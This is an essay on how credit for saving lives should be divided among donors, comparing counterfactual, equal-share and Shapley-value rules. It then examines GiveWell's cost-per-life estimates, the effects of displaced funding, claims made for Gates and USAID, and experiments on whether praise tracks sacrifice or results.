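Equal shares and Shapley values match here only because the two donors are interchangeable. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) describes a job that will produce 100 units of good, at an organisation with several equally qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. With three applicants, equal division gives the organisation and each applicant 25. The counterfactual rule gives the organisation 100 and each applicant zero. The Shapley value gives the organisation 75, because it adds 100 unless it comes first, which happens in a quarter of the possible orders, and gives each applicant about 8.3.

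The counterfactual rule is hardest to accept when it gives every donor zero credit. Ten people are alive because two donors paid, yet under the rule neither donor saved anyone. Sempere makes the same complaint about Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. If each would have invented it without the other, neither had any counterfactual impact.

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when there was more than enough to bring it about. In Parfit's Third Rescue Mission, five people stand on the platform but the lift needs only four, so none of the five makes a difference. Parfit accepts that none of them individually benefits the miners, but he denies that this settles how to judge what they did. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither killer made him worse off, given what the other did. Both still acted wrongly,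 because together they killed him. Parfit argues that people likewise ought to do some acts because those acts belong to a set that together helps people.

This seems to bring back the Share-of-the-Total View, because if belonging to a successful group matters, you may have a reason to join the miners' rescue. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Eggleston thinks Parfit's position commits him to saying that mere participation can matter, which would conflict with Parfit's reasons for rejecting equal shares.

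Parfit's best safeguard is a further condition about what people know. He imagines altruists pouring pints of water into a cart for wounded men in the desert. The cart holds a thousand pints, and you arrive with one more when it is full. The earlier altruists had good reason to contribute, since they couldn't know that you would come. You have no reason to add your pint, because you can see that it will only make the cart overflow. So the two donors who each paid for the whole project did the right thing if neither had reason to expect the other. A donor who knew that the bill was already paid should have sent the money elsewhere.

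### The case for Shapley values

Sempere wants donors to use Shapley values to choose projects as well as to divide credit. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. A large project needs $2,000 and would produce 15 units of good, while two smaller ones need $1,000 each and would produce 10 units apiece. If both donors back the large project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, and neither can do better by switching alone. But each donor's Shapley value is only 7.5 for the large project, compared with 10 for a small one. Donors who chose by Shapley value would therefore both switch, and the total good would rise from 15 units to 20.

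The counterfactual figures are still correct. If one donor moves alone, the other donor's $1,000 is left in a project that needs $2,000, and the total falls from 15 to 10. The two donors need to talk to each other. Parfit discusses choices with this structure and says that, besides doing the best they can given what others are doing, people should ask whether they belong to a group that could do better together and, if possible, persuade the others.

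Now suppose the other donor has already paid $1,000 to the large project and can't get it back. Comparing 7.5 with ten would lead you to abandon the project, and the world would lose five units. The same problem arises in the miners case. Your Shapley value as one of five people on the platform is 20, so maximising it would lead you to join the platform instead of helping the ten people who need you.

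In the discussion below David Manheim's essay *Cooperative or competitive altruism*, defenders answer that the calculation should treat choices already made as fixed and divide credit only among people whose decisions are still open. When only one decision is open, the Shapley value equals the counterfactual difference, and the mistake disappears. This is true, but it removes much of the advantage, because a donor now has to predict who could still change their mind, and someone who predicts that well would also get the counterfactuals right.

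Manheim's own argument concerns cases in which many decisions are open at once. If three teams each have an independent 50 per cent chance of developing a vaccine, the chance that a particular team succeeds while both others fail is 12.5 per cent. The three teams' figures add up to 37.5 per cent, but the chance of getting at least one vaccine is 87.5 per cent. If every team's backers counted only their own 12.5 per cent, they might all turn down research well worth funding. Manheim thinks effective altruists are often in this position now that they have enough money for other big funders to take it into account.

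A reader of the essay replied that 12.5 per cent is the right figure only for a team that knows the other two are going ahead. One team working alone has a 50 per cent chance, a second adds 25 percentage points, and a third adds 12.5. If a vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2, the total expected net benefit is 2 with either one or two teams but only 1 with three, so the third attempt is a waste. But with three teams in the calculation, each has a Shapley value of about 2.3 before costs, which is more than the 2 it would spend, so all three would go ahead. Teams that share a goal would do better to agree that only one or two of them will try, and to choose which ones at random.

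Manheim is right that a funder can't treat other funders' decisions as fixed when they are watching what it does. That is a reason to predict their reactions and cooperate where possible, but not to prefer an option that will save fewer people because it brings a larger share of the credit.

### Gifts that may change nothing

A small donor may have a different worry, which is that the true number is zero. Budolfson and Spears, in a chapter published in 2019, treat the good done per dollar donated as the product of three factors:

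- how much more good the charity does when it increases its activity
- how much its activity increases when its budget grows
- how much its budget grows when one person donates.

If any factor is zero, so is the product. Budolfson and Spears call this the "hidden zero problem", and they are especially concerned about the last factor. A charity can rank highest on the other two and still do nothing extra with a particular person's gift. For example, a foundation might top up a malaria charity to the same budget every year. If a woman gives $500, the foundation gives $500 less, and the charity buys the same number of tablets. Any good she does then depends on funging, meaning what the foundation does with the money it saved.

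The second factor can be zero because of a threshold. Suppose the malaria charity can order medicine only in batches that cost $50,000, and each batch saves ten people. Most gifts of $500 buy no additional medicine, since the charity would have ordered the same number of batches without them, but one gift in every hundred completes a batch. If the donor has no idea how close the charity is to its next order, her chance of completing a batch is one in a hundred. The expected value of her gift is therefore 0.01 × 10, or a tenth of a life, the same as if the charity bought tablets one at a time. The man's $1 million pays for twenty batches whatever the charity's balance, so the threshold doesn't change his total of 200 lives.

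Parfit defends this reasoning against the view that very small chances don't count. He cites an estimate that one vote in a large marginal state has about a one in a hundred million chance of deciding an American presidential election. With 200 million Americans at the time, voting was worthwhile if electing the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half of what the voter gave up to vote. A nuclear engineer who ignored every one-in-a-million risk, in reactors with many parts that run every day, would soon cause a catastrophe.

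A one-in-a-hundred chance is a reasonable estimate for a donor who knows nothing about the charity's balance. But if the charity announces on the last day of its appeal that it is $40,000 short, a $500 gift will almost certainly make no difference, and if it is $300 short, the same gift will save ten people. A charity that always keeps a comfortable reserve, or a foundation that always rounds up the last order, may also remove the threshold without the donor knowing. The gift's chance of saving the ten people is then zero, and so is the expected number of lives it saves.

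Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, raise a harder problem about causes whose threshold is unknown. Foot-binding in China lasted for a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. Persuading the first families did little measurable good and may have harmed their daughters' chances of marriage, while persuading the family that tipped the balance had almost all the value. An evaluator who looked at past results just before that point would have seen no results from the money spent. Shapley values don't solve this, because computing them requires knowing what every possible group of contributors would have achieved.

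A donor can still guess the probability of reaching such a tipping point, and it would be silly to treat an unknown chance as no chance. But the resulting expected value is only as reliable as the guess. Côté and Steuwer conclude that evaluators can't distinguish the best charities as finely as they would like, and that donors may reasonably take a risk on campaigns against practices such as child marriage.

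They accept that mosquito nets are different, because a little more money buys a few more nets. When benefits rise in proportion to money, the counterfactual credits add up to the total benefit. If taking away GiveWell's $64 million would have shrunk the Congolese campaign in proportion, GiveWell's counterfactual credit is about 15,500 deaths averted, the same as its share by money. The rules' results differ most when contributors depend on each other or duplicate each other's work.

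A donation for nets could still save no additional lives if large funders intend to buy all the nets anyway. In November, Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and its partner foundation would add $2 billion for malaria alone. Someone about to give $500 might reasonably ask what is left to pay for.

In *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, Lewars (2026) argues that it makes no sense to call a charity "full", because nearly any project can use more money at some lower rate of return. He points out that before the August grant, GiveWell expected half of the 92 million nets to go unfunded, and that donations to one of GiveWell's public funds paid for $57.9 million of that grant. Lewars acknowledges that he advises wealthy donors for a living, and he wrote before the November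 commitment. The Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies the nets, says in *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) that it could use $4 billion to $5 billion in new funding over six years, though it has an obvious interest in that figure. Still, a gift to such a charity is much more likely to do somewhat less good than expected, or to do it later, than to do no good at all.

### Choosing, sharing credit and giving praise

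For a donor deciding where to give, the right number is the expected counterfactual difference in lives saved, allowing for how other people will react. The other rules can help by warning a donor who has forgotten to talk to someone, but they give the wrong answer whenever the option with a larger share of the credit saves fewer lives.

Dividing credit is a different task. If five foundations want to publish a joint report without counting any life twice, or an evaluator wants to compare their records, the foundations' figures have to add up to the total number of lives saved. Shapley values meet this requirement. They also give interchangeable contributors the same credit, give no credit to anyone who would add nothing to any group, and ensure that nobody gains by waiting to pay last.

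They also have a serious weakness, which is that a charity's credit depends on how many contributors the government is counted as. In Sempere's invented example, an Indian state spends $60 million to vaccinate 30 per cent of its ten million people. A charity then spends $100,000 on reminders, which raises the rate to 35 per cent, or another 500,000 people. Treating the government as one contributor gives the charity credit for 250,000 vaccinations, at 40 cents each. Treating it as ten indispensable agencies cuts the charity's credit to about 45,000, at $2.20 each, although the reminders and their effect are the same.

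The price of a life varies in the same way. If a $5,000 gift saves someone only with the help of three other indispensable parties, Sempere calculates that the donor's Shapley value is a quarter of a life. By that measure, the man with $1 million has saved 50 people. He would have saved two if there were a hundred indispensable parties, including him, although in either case 200 people would have died without his money.

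Some bad-tempered arguments come from confusing who deserves credit for saving a life with what a donor should do. The philosopher Leif Wenar asks whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a Malawian boy from malaria, when other people developed the nets and the boy's mother chose to trust the aid workers and use one. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* accuses him of repeating an error that Parfit exposed in 1984. Its example is a choice between paying $100 for a person to deliver life-saving medicine and paying $100 for a robot to do it. If credit were divided equally among the people involved, the robot would be twice as good a choice, which is absurd. But as a reader commented below the post, Wenar seems to have been talking about who deserves credit, not what to do. The donor and the mother can each correctly say that the boy would have died if they hadn't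 acted, and neither would be claiming all the credit.

Praise needn't follow any of these numbers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a formula for how much someone is to blame for a bad outcome. When the better alternative would have cost the person more, it comes to

blame = d × (N − c) / N.

Here d is how much more likely the person's action made the outcome than the alternative would have, judged by the person's beliefs beforehand. The extra cost to the person of the alternative is c, and a larger N gives that cost less weight. Suppose a rich person and a poor person each decline to give $5,000 that they are certain would save a life, so d is 1 for both. If N is 10, and c is 1 for the rich person and 8 for the poor person, their blame is 0.9 and 0.2 respectively, although the same number of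 lives was at stake.

The formula covers only blame, but praise plausibly depends on similar things. If the two donors who each paid for the whole project both believed that ten people would otherwise die, and gave up a good deal to prevent it, each deserves as much praise as if she had acted alone, even though neither gift made a counterfactual difference. If the second donor instead knew about the first gift and paid only to have her name on the plaque, she deserves hardly any praise for the lives saved, although her equal share and her Shapley value are each still five lives. Experiments can test whether ordinary observers give less praise to a donor when somebody else would have given in her place.

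Sidgwick's reason for praising people, which is to get more of whatever is useful and scarce, gives a different result again. When the miners come up, the crowd will naturally cheer the four people on the platform. But the person who worked out that they weren't needed there, and went to save the ten, did something fewer people would think of doing, and a utilitarian would want more people to copy it.

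## Estimates of lives saved per dollar

Any rule for sharing credit for saved lives depends on an estimate of how many were saved. Charities have often made this estimate badly. GiveWell (2017) reprints a passage in which Singer describes Nothing But Nets, an American campaign that told donors a $10 mosquito net could save a life. Most children who receive a net would have survived without one, so the economist Jeffrey Sachs estimated that a hundred nets save one child a year. If nets last five years, those hundred nets save five children for $1,000, or $200 each. Singer pointed out that even this figure was unreliable because some families never use their nets. GiveWell's current estimate for nets is $5,500 per life.

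Experts make large mistakes too. In 2011 GiveWell checked one figure in a disease control report it had relied on and found errors that made the figure wrong by a factor of about 100. It now does its own analysis of every grant it seriously considers.

### One grant in Chad

In June 2025 GiveWell recommended a $10.4 million grant to Malaria Consortium, a charity whose workers deliver preventive medicine door to door in the months when malaria peaks. The grant will extend the programme to 31 more districts of Chad and continue it in another 12. The estimate in GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — SMC Expansion in Chad (June 2025)* (2025) comes mostly from multiplication.

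| Step | GiveWell's best guess | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of protecting one child for a season | $8 | 1.3 million children protected |
| Yearly risk of death from malaria and related causes without the medicine | 0.48% | 6,240 deaths expected |
| Share of those deaths that occur in the treated season | 70% | 4,370 deaths |
| Reduction in deaths among children who take the medicine | 79% | 3,450 deaths prevented |
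| $10.4 million divided by deaths prevented | | about $3,000 per death |

The cost is the most certain of these numbers, because the charity has run the programme for years and knows what it spends. Medicines, other supplies and freight take up only about a quarter of the budget, and delivery takes more than half.

The death rate is much less certain. GiveWell averages two international models' estimates of malaria deaths in Chad, one of which is more than double the other. As far as GiveWell can tell, neither model uses direct evidence of causes of death in Chad, and the latest relevant surveys it could find date from 2014–15 and 2017. Its staff think there is an even chance that the true rate lies between 0.1 and 0.8 per cent. Preventing a death would cost about $14,500 at the lower rate and about $1,800 at the higher rate.

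GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) explains where the 79 per cent comes from. A pooled analysis of several trials found that the medicine cut malaria cases by 75 per cent. GiveWell adjusted this slightly and assumed that deaths fall in the same proportion as cases. But one large study of real campaigns found a drop in cases of only about 25 to 55 per cent. GiveWell still trusts the trials more, though it doesn't know what explains the gap. If the campaign in Chad cut deaths by 40 per cent, the cost would be about $6,000 per death prevented.

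For the Chad grant, GiveWell then adds 34 per cent for benefits and drawbacks that the main calculation omits. It takes off 8 per cent for factors specific to the charity and roughly another 8 per cent for the grant's effects on other funders. It also counts the extra money that children may earn as adults because they had less malaria, which makes up about 17 per cent of the modelled benefits.

Combining income gains and lives saved into one total requires a value judgment. GiveWell treats preventing a young child's death from malaria as 116 times as valuable as doubling one person's consumption for a year. On that scale, the grant does about 16 times as much good as giving out the same amount in cash. Someone who rejects the 116 figure should also reject the 16, but can still accept the $3,000 estimate because it doesn't depend on that judgment.

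The programme may save fewer people than the table suggests, because it treats many of the same children every year. GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* explains that the organisation's models assume each round of treatment saves different children. If the medicine saves a frail girl in 2026 and again in 2027, it has prevented two deaths, but only one more person is alive.

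### Average costs and the next dollar

GiveWell (2021) last updated its guide to these estimates in November 2025. It puts the average cost of saving a life at:

- $3,500 for vitamin A supplements
- $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine
- $4,500 for cash incentives to vaccinate infants
- $5,500 for mosquito nets.

These are averages for grants made from 2022 to 2024, rounded up to the nearest $500. GiveWell doesn't think its models can detect a difference of a few hundred dollars, so these figures alone give a donor little reason to choose vitamin A over malaria medicine.

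Location matters more. GiveWell's list of individual grants from 2024 puts the cost of saving a life with vitamin A at $953 in Niger and $17,271 in Côte d'Ivoire. At those prices, the vain donor's $1 million would save about 1,050 people in Niger or about 58 in Côte d'Ivoire. The estimates can also change quickly. When GiveWell moved to a new version of its vitamin A model between August and December 2024, its estimate for Cameroon fell from about $14,600 to $9,300, while its estimate for Adamawa State in Nigeria rose from $6,600 to about $9,600.

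A donor should care about the marginal cost, which is the cost of saving a life with the next gift. GiveWell imagines a charity that can spend $1 million on nets where malaria is worst, saving 200 people, and another $2 million where it is less common, saving 250. The average cost is about $6,700 per life. But once earlier donors have paid for the worst areas, the next donor's money goes to the areas with less malaria, where saving a life costs $8,000.

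A cost per life is also misleading when the spending and the lives saved cover different sets of grants. GiveWell (2026) reports that it directed $427 million in the year to January 2026 and expects the programmes it supported to save 86,000 lives. The 86,000 covers only grants meant mainly to reduce deaths, while the $427 million also paid for research, family planning and other work. Dividing the two gives almost $5,000 per life, which is consistent with the published range, but the grants aimed at saving lives must have cost less than that per life. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, its top charities received only 29 per cent of the money, so their averages describe a minority of what GiveWell now funds.

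### What happens to displaced money

Funging makes these calculations harder, because a gift may lead another funder to spend its money elsewhere. Suppose the vain donor gives $1 million to a programme that saves one life for every $4,000 it spends. If no other funder withdraws money, the gift saves 250 people. If the government withdraws $200,000 in response, the programme grows by only $800,000 and saves 200 more people. But the government will spend the $200,000 on something else, which may also save lives.

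GiveWell estimates in a spreadsheet that saving a life through extra government health spending on children under five costs $12,254. If all $200,000 of the displaced money went to such programmes, it would save about 16 people, for a net total of 216. But GiveWell assumes that only 45 per cent of government health spending goes to young children. The other 55 per cent goes to older people, at $30,000 per life saved. The combined cost is about $18,000 per life, so the displaced money saves 11 people instead of 16.

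Even that is slightly generous, because GiveWell assumes that 80 per cent of displaced malaria money stays in health and the rest goes to education and social security.

| What the government does with the $200,000 | Lives that money saves | Net lives saved by the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it in the malaria programme | 50 | 250 |
| Spends it all on health care for children under five | 16 | 216 |
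| Spends it on health care for all ages | 11 | 211 |
| Spends 80% on health care, the rest on education and social security | 9 | 209 |
| Wastes it | 0 | 200 |

GiveWell calls its figures for government health spending rough calculations, but the exact use of the displaced money makes little difference here. The amount displaced matters more. If the government withdrew $600,000 instead of $200,000, the net figure would fall to about 126, even with the same mix of spending.

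For each grant, GiveWell has to guess how much other funders would have paid for anyway. In GiveWell's (2024) example from Nigeria, $3,000 buys a full season of malaria medicine for 498 children. GiveWell expects this to prevent 1.3 deaths, or one death after adjusting for what other funders would have done. According to its report on the medicine, the adjustment lowered cost-effectiveness by 7 to 51 per cent, depending on the place. When it published the report in 2024, GiveWell had not yet checked systematically whether other funders had filled the gaps it left, which would be the most direct test of these guesses.

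A gift can become more valuable when other funders give less. In Chad, GiveWell cut its estimate of the risk of crowding out other funders from 30 to 10 per cent. One reason was that the Global Fund, a large international funder of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria programmes, faced uncertain funding and seemed unlikely to pay for new districts.

GiveWell's published costs per life saved already include an allowance for displaced government money, so subtracting it again would count it twice. The figures don't account for how GiveWell changes its own grants in response to donations. GiveWell explains that $50 given to a vitamin A programme it was going to fund anyway may in effect buy mosquito nets instead. For this reason, GiveWell publishes the results of its grants and not those of individual donations.

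### What a billion dollars does to the price

A very large donor can change the price of saving a life. In July, Coefficient Giving announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it would raise its funding for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. It also said that its previous commitments, more than $1 billion over about a decade, had saved over 100,000 lives.

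That last estimate relies on GiveWell's figures, so it doesn't independently confirm them. It also doesn't mean that Coefficient Giving paid $10,000 per life, because both numbers are minimums and some of the grants GiveWell recommends have other aims, such as reducing anaemia in India by adding iron to flour.

Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes an exercise in which researchers from Coefficient Giving and GiveWell assessed a sample of each other's grants. For GiveWell's grants, Coefficient Giving's estimates of cost-effectiveness were on average only 1.11 times GiveWell's. For Coefficient Giving's own grants, many of which fund riskier research and policy work, its estimates were about three times GiveWell's. The estimates were therefore much closer for delivering medicine and nets than for changing laws or inventing treatments.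 Coefficient Giving cautions against taking such estimates literally.

Spending more means accepting less good per dollar. Coefficient Giving used to require its health grants to save a year of healthy life for about $50, and now it will pay up to $100. GiveWell has lowered its minimum from eight times as much good per dollar as cash transfers to six times. Coefficient Giving is spending faster mainly because it expects other donors to arrive later, after which the cheapest opportunities will be gone. It also thinks that advanced AI might make the world rich enough to need less aid.

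The July announcement described the increase as a one-off surge, but November's $3.5 billion commitment brings the total for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion, according to Reid. GiveWell will send some of its new malaria money through the Global Fund, and Global Fund (2026) has announced a first $55 million. Reid says this money will support only malaria programmes that meet GiveWell's standard. Funging could still weaken the effect if the Global Fund responded by moving its own malaria money to less useful programmes.

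### Programme totals and the claims made for Bill Gates

The Global Fund says its partnership has saved 70 million lives since 2002. Gavi (2026), an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, reports 23 million lives saved. GiveWell estimates that the $1.45 billion it directed to its current top charities from 2009 to 2024 will save about 340,000 people, at an average of about $4,300 each.

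These totals measure different things. GiveWell tries to estimate what its money added to what others were already doing. The Global Fund's 70 million covers the work of a whole partnership, including governments, health workers and charities. A large total is good evidence that treating AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria works, but a donor can't infer from it how many more people another $1 million would save.

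The Gates Foundation helped to create Gavi and has given a great deal to the Global Fund, but governments provide most of the money for both, so totals like these cannot be credited to Bill Gates alone. In *The Bill Gates Problem* (2023), the journalist Tim Schwab challenges claims that Gates has saved tens of millions of lives, partly because much of the research behind them comes from organisations that the foundation funds.

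The Gates Foundation's best-known number comes from Bill and Melinda Gates's 2017 annual letter, which celebrated 122 million children's lives saved since 1990. The letter compared actual child deaths with the number expected if mortality rates had stayed at their 1990 level. It presented the result as global progress, and the foundation cannot have caused all of it, since it opened only in 2000. Child mortality would also have fallen in many countries without any foundation, as people became richer and more mothers had gone to school.

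Estimating how many more people would have died without Gates's money requires working out what governments would have done instead. They might have founded something like Gavi a few years later, or never. The answer could be far below the advertised totals and still be enormous, since one per cent of the Global Fund's and Gavi's combined 93 million would be 930,000 people. Schwab is right that a funder's influence over research is a reason to check the numbers, but not to treat them as zero.

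### The *Lancet* study of American aid

The same problem arises in reverse when a donor stops giving. In January 2025 the Trump administration suspended most American foreign aid, and in March it announced that it would cancel 83 per cent of the programmes of USAID, the government's main aid agency. Elon Musk, who led the administration's cost-cutting drive, said nobody had died because of a brief pause in aid. In May Gates told the *Financial Times* that the world's richest man was killing the world's poorest children.

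*Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues, 2025) estimated that USAID's funding prevented 91.8 million deaths between 2001 and 2021, including 30.4 million among children under five. It also projected that the cuts to this funding would cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030.

To estimate what would have happened without USAID, the researchers collected yearly data for 133 countries and sorted each country in each year into one of four bands, from less than $2 of USAID money per person to more than $7. They used a statistical model to see how death rates changed as countries' funding changed. The model adjusted for national income, health spending, clean water, doctors and other influences, and for permanent differences between countries. Compared with the lowest band, the highest had a 15 per cent lower death rate overall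 and a 32 per cent lower rate among young children.

The researchers converted the percentages into deaths by setting USAID funding to zero in the model and leaving everything else unchanged. For example, if a country in the highest band had 85,000 deaths in a year, a 15 per cent reduction implies that it would have had 100,000 without the aid, so the aid prevented 15,000. The 91.8 million is the sum of these differences across countries and years.

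The forecast compares a future in which funding stays at its 2023 level with one in which it falls by 83 per cent in 2025 and then stops completely until 2030. The second has 14.05 million more deaths, with an uncertainty interval from 8.5 million to 19.7 million.

Some of the results are what we would expect if the aid saved lives. The reductions were largest for diseases that American programmes targeted, at 65 per cent for HIV/AIDS and 51 per cent for malaria. The researchers also found no significant link between the aid and deaths from injuries, which it should hardly have affected.

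Still, the totals are less certain than the direction of the effect. Governments don't hand out aid at random, and countries that received more American money may have received more from other donors at the same time. The main model doesn't include other donors' aid, so its estimate of USAID's effect could include some of theirs. Cavalcanti and colleagues acknowledge that omitted factors might have affected the estimate, and they describe their findings as strong support for a causal effect but not definitive evidence.

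The death counts are partly estimates, since the study took its mortality data from the Global Burden of Disease project, one of the two sources GiveWell found so uncertain for Chad. The interval around the 91.8 million, from 85.7 million to 98.3 million, also seems too narrow. The model's estimate of the reduction in the highest band ranges from 7 to 22 per cent, and a threefold range seems unlikely to produce a total accurate to within about 7 per cent.

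The implied cost per life saved also makes it more likely that the paper overestimates the deaths USAID prevented. The paper's figures for average funding per country in 2001, 2011 and 2021 suggest that USAID spent roughly $600 billion over the whole period, or about $7,000 for each death prevented. Some of that money went to governance, trade and infrastructure, so it would be surprising if the whole budget had saved lives nearly as cheaply as the best charities GiveWell can find. It is possible, though, because HIV treatment saved a great many people and some opportunities in the early years were probably very cheap.

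Other researchers have estimated fewer deaths from the cuts. *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts* (Kenny and Sandefur, 2025) uses financial data to the end of the fiscal year and estimates 500,000 to 1 million lives lost from the fall in outlays, the money the government paid out. Based on obligations, which are commitments to pay, it estimates 670,000 to 1.6 million potential deaths. Cavalcanti and colleagues estimated about 1.8 million deaths for 2025 alone.

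Projections also depend heavily on assumptions about future aid. CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030* reports on a study of aid from all donors, not just the United States, which projected 9.4 million additional deaths if current trends continued and 22.6 million if the cuts became severe. The first number is lower than the 14 million for American aid alone because it is based on a gradual decline, while the *Lancet* forecast assumes that USAID's money disappears. *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding* describes such estimates as consistent with one another. That is only mildly reassuring, since several of them come from comparing countries' death rates with their aid per person and could share the same errors.

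The 14 million figure also leaves out any response by other funders. If African governments or private donors replace part of the missing money, fewer people will die. Some have already begun to. GiveWell approved 25 grants worth $53 million in its 2025 year to meet urgent needs created by the cuts. That is a small fraction of the more than $35 billion a year the agency managed, so private donors can't replace most of it.

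Musk's claim that a brief pause killed nobody was implausible even when he made it, and the pause became permanent for most programmes. The cuts could have killed nobody only if even the lowest estimate, half a million deaths, were entirely wrong. Gates's accusation is harder to assess because it combines a number of deaths with a judgment of blame. Models can help estimate the number, but whether ending aid counts as killing, and how much of the blame belongs to Musk when a president and Congress also had power over the money, are moral and political questions.

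### What a cost per life leaves out

GiveWell acknowledges that its estimates don't capture every cost and benefit, and some of the omissions are harms. For example, giving malaria medicine to millions of children will probably help the parasite become resistant to the drugs. In its 2024 report, GiveWell reduced its estimate by 4 per cent for existing resistance but deducted nothing for resistance that might develop later. If the drugs stop working in ten years, the estimate for a donation made today will not include the resulting deaths.

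The calculation also omits harms that a donor did before giving, because it starts when the money reaches the charity. Suppose the vain donor made his $1 million by selling fake malaria tablets that led to 300 deaths. At $4,000 per life, his gift would still save 250 people. Anyone judging his life as a whole should count the 300 deaths. A charity deciding whether to take the cheque has to ask the narrower question of whether taking it would help him sell more fake tablets, because refusing it would not bring back anyone who had died.

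The calculation also leaves out motive and credit. The estimate for Chad would be the same whatever the donor's reasons, and it doesn't divide the 3,450 prevented deaths among the people who helped prevent them. Even if we knew exactly how many lives Gates had saved, whether one million or ten million, we would still have to judge his meetings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein separately.

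## Experiments on whether praise follows sacrifice or results

People who judge Bill Gates already know a lot about him, so it is hard to tell from their opinions how much weight they give to any single fact, such as the number of lives he has saved. Psychologists avoid this problem by inventing donors, changing one fact at a time and asking strangers to rate them. If people give donors credit for saving lives, they should rate a donor higher when the gift saves more lives.

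### Ten times the money or ten times the good

In *Moral Reputation and the Psychology of Giving*, Johnson (2019) varied a donor's sacrifice separately from the good the donation did. He recruited 598 Americans through the paid-task website Mechanical Turk and excluded 65 who failed an attention check. In one version, a donor named Julia gives $20, $200 or $2,000 to a health charity, and her donation cures the blindness of either one Ethiopian child or ten. Other versions involved hunger, education and shelter after a hurricane. Participants rated how praiseworthy the action was from 0 to 10, then rated the donor's character from ordinary to saint-like.

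Praise rose with the size of the gift (b = 0.40, p < .001) but not detectably with the number of people helped (b = 0.08, p = .26). Each b is the change in the rating, in points, per coded unit, and Johnson coded the two variables differently. He coded the three gift sizes as −1, 0 and 1, so the estimated effect of giving ten times as much is 0.40 points. He coded the number helped as −1 or 1, a difference of two units, so the estimated effect of helping ten times as many people is twice 0.08, or 0.16 points.

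The table puts this study and three variations on it in the same terms, assuming that Johnson used the same coding throughout.

| Donation | Extra praise for the next larger gift | Extra praise for helping ten times as many people |
|---|---|---|
| Money for people abroad | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Money for Americans | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Money from a donor known to be generous | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Time instead of money | 0.09 | 0.34 |

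Observers probably give some credit for results, so Johnson's conclusion that sacrifice almost entirely explains the praise people give for donations of money seems a little too strong. In the first study, the 95 per cent confidence interval for helping ten times as many people runs from a loss of 0.12 points to a gain of 0.44, which includes the 0.40 that people awarded for ten times the money. All three money studies also lean towards some credit for helping more people. The contrast is sharper for judgments of character, where a larger gift added 0.45 points and helping more people added only 0.04. But sacrifice didn't count for much either, since Julia gained less than one point out of ten by giving $2,000 instead of $20.

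For the study of generous donors, Johnson recruited another 600 Americans and excluded 91. He told participants, for example, that Rob was a receptionist who earned about $31,000 a year and gave away about 30 per cent of it. If people use sacrifice as evidence of character, the size of one donation should affect their judgments less once they have better evidence. The effect of a larger gift on character ratings fell from 0.45 to 0.07, which fits this prediction well. Its effect on praise fell from 0.40 to 0.25, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

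Another, simpler reason may be that Rob gives away about $9,300 a year in any case, so a bigger cheque for hurricane victims means smaller cheques for someone else and costs him nothing extra. Even an observer who cared only about sacrifice would have little reason to praise him more. Johnson had not predicted that the number of people helped would begin to matter in this study, and he advises caution about that result until someone replicates it.

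When donors gave time instead of money, observers rewarded them for results (p = .007) but not for the amount of time they gave (p = .32). Johnson suggests that a volunteer seems responsible for what her work achieves, while someone who writes a cheque leaves the results to the charity's experts. A volunteer who achieves very little may also look incompetent.

### Lives, hardship and useful advice

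*Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers* (Erlandsson, Wingren and Andersson, 2020) is the closest test of whether people consider the number of lives saved. It describes a doctor who volunteers in the poor areas of Rio de Janeiro, saves either 5 or 40 lives a year, and outside working hours either shares the hardships of the area or lives in luxury. In the larger study, 459 Americans rated their impressions of several such helpers on a scale from −2 to 5.

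Saving eight times as many people raised the doctor's average rating from 3.62 to 3.92, while hardship raised it from 3.35 to 4.21. The doctor who saved 5 people a year and suffered for it scored 4.17, compared with 3.60 for the one who saved 40 a year and lived comfortably in a nice apartment. Each participant saw only one version of the doctor, so nobody weighed the extra lives against her comfort. Participants rated only the doctor herself, giving their first impression of her and how sympathetic and moral she seemed.

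Erlandsson and colleagues found a similar pattern with surgeons: participants rated one who saved 140 refugees a year only slightly higher than one who saved 28 (3.97 versus 3.78). Participants also rated a lottery winner who received requests from twelve organisations higher when he split $5,000 among all twelve (2.89) than when he gave $30,000 to one (2.46). This is a difficulty for anyone who advises donors to give everything to the best charity, because observers may notice the eleven refusals.

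In Japan, Kawamura, Ohtsubo and Kusumi found in *Effects of Cost and Benefit of Prosocial Behavior on Reputation* that results mattered a good deal. Their 274 participants each read 48 descriptions of everyday help. In one, someone spends either many hours or a few minutes advising a colleague who has failed at work, and the advice either helps a lot or turns out to be irrelevant. On seven-point scales, useful help raised the helper's perceived competence by 2.32 points and warmth by 0.47. Help that required more sacrifice raised perceived warmth by 0.39 points and had no effect on perceived competence. Usefulness also raised participants' willingness to help the helper in return by 0.85 points, while sacrifice raised it by 0.18.

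These findings conflict with Johnson's, but differences between the two experiments could explain the conflict. Johnson's less effective donation still cured a child, while the unhelpful advice achieved almost nothing, and people may notice the difference between some good and none more easily than between some and more. Good advice also depends on the adviser's skill. Finally, every participant in the advice experiment saw both useful and useless help, which made the two easy to compare. Kawamura and colleagues acknowledge that the effects might have been smaller if each person had seen only one kind.

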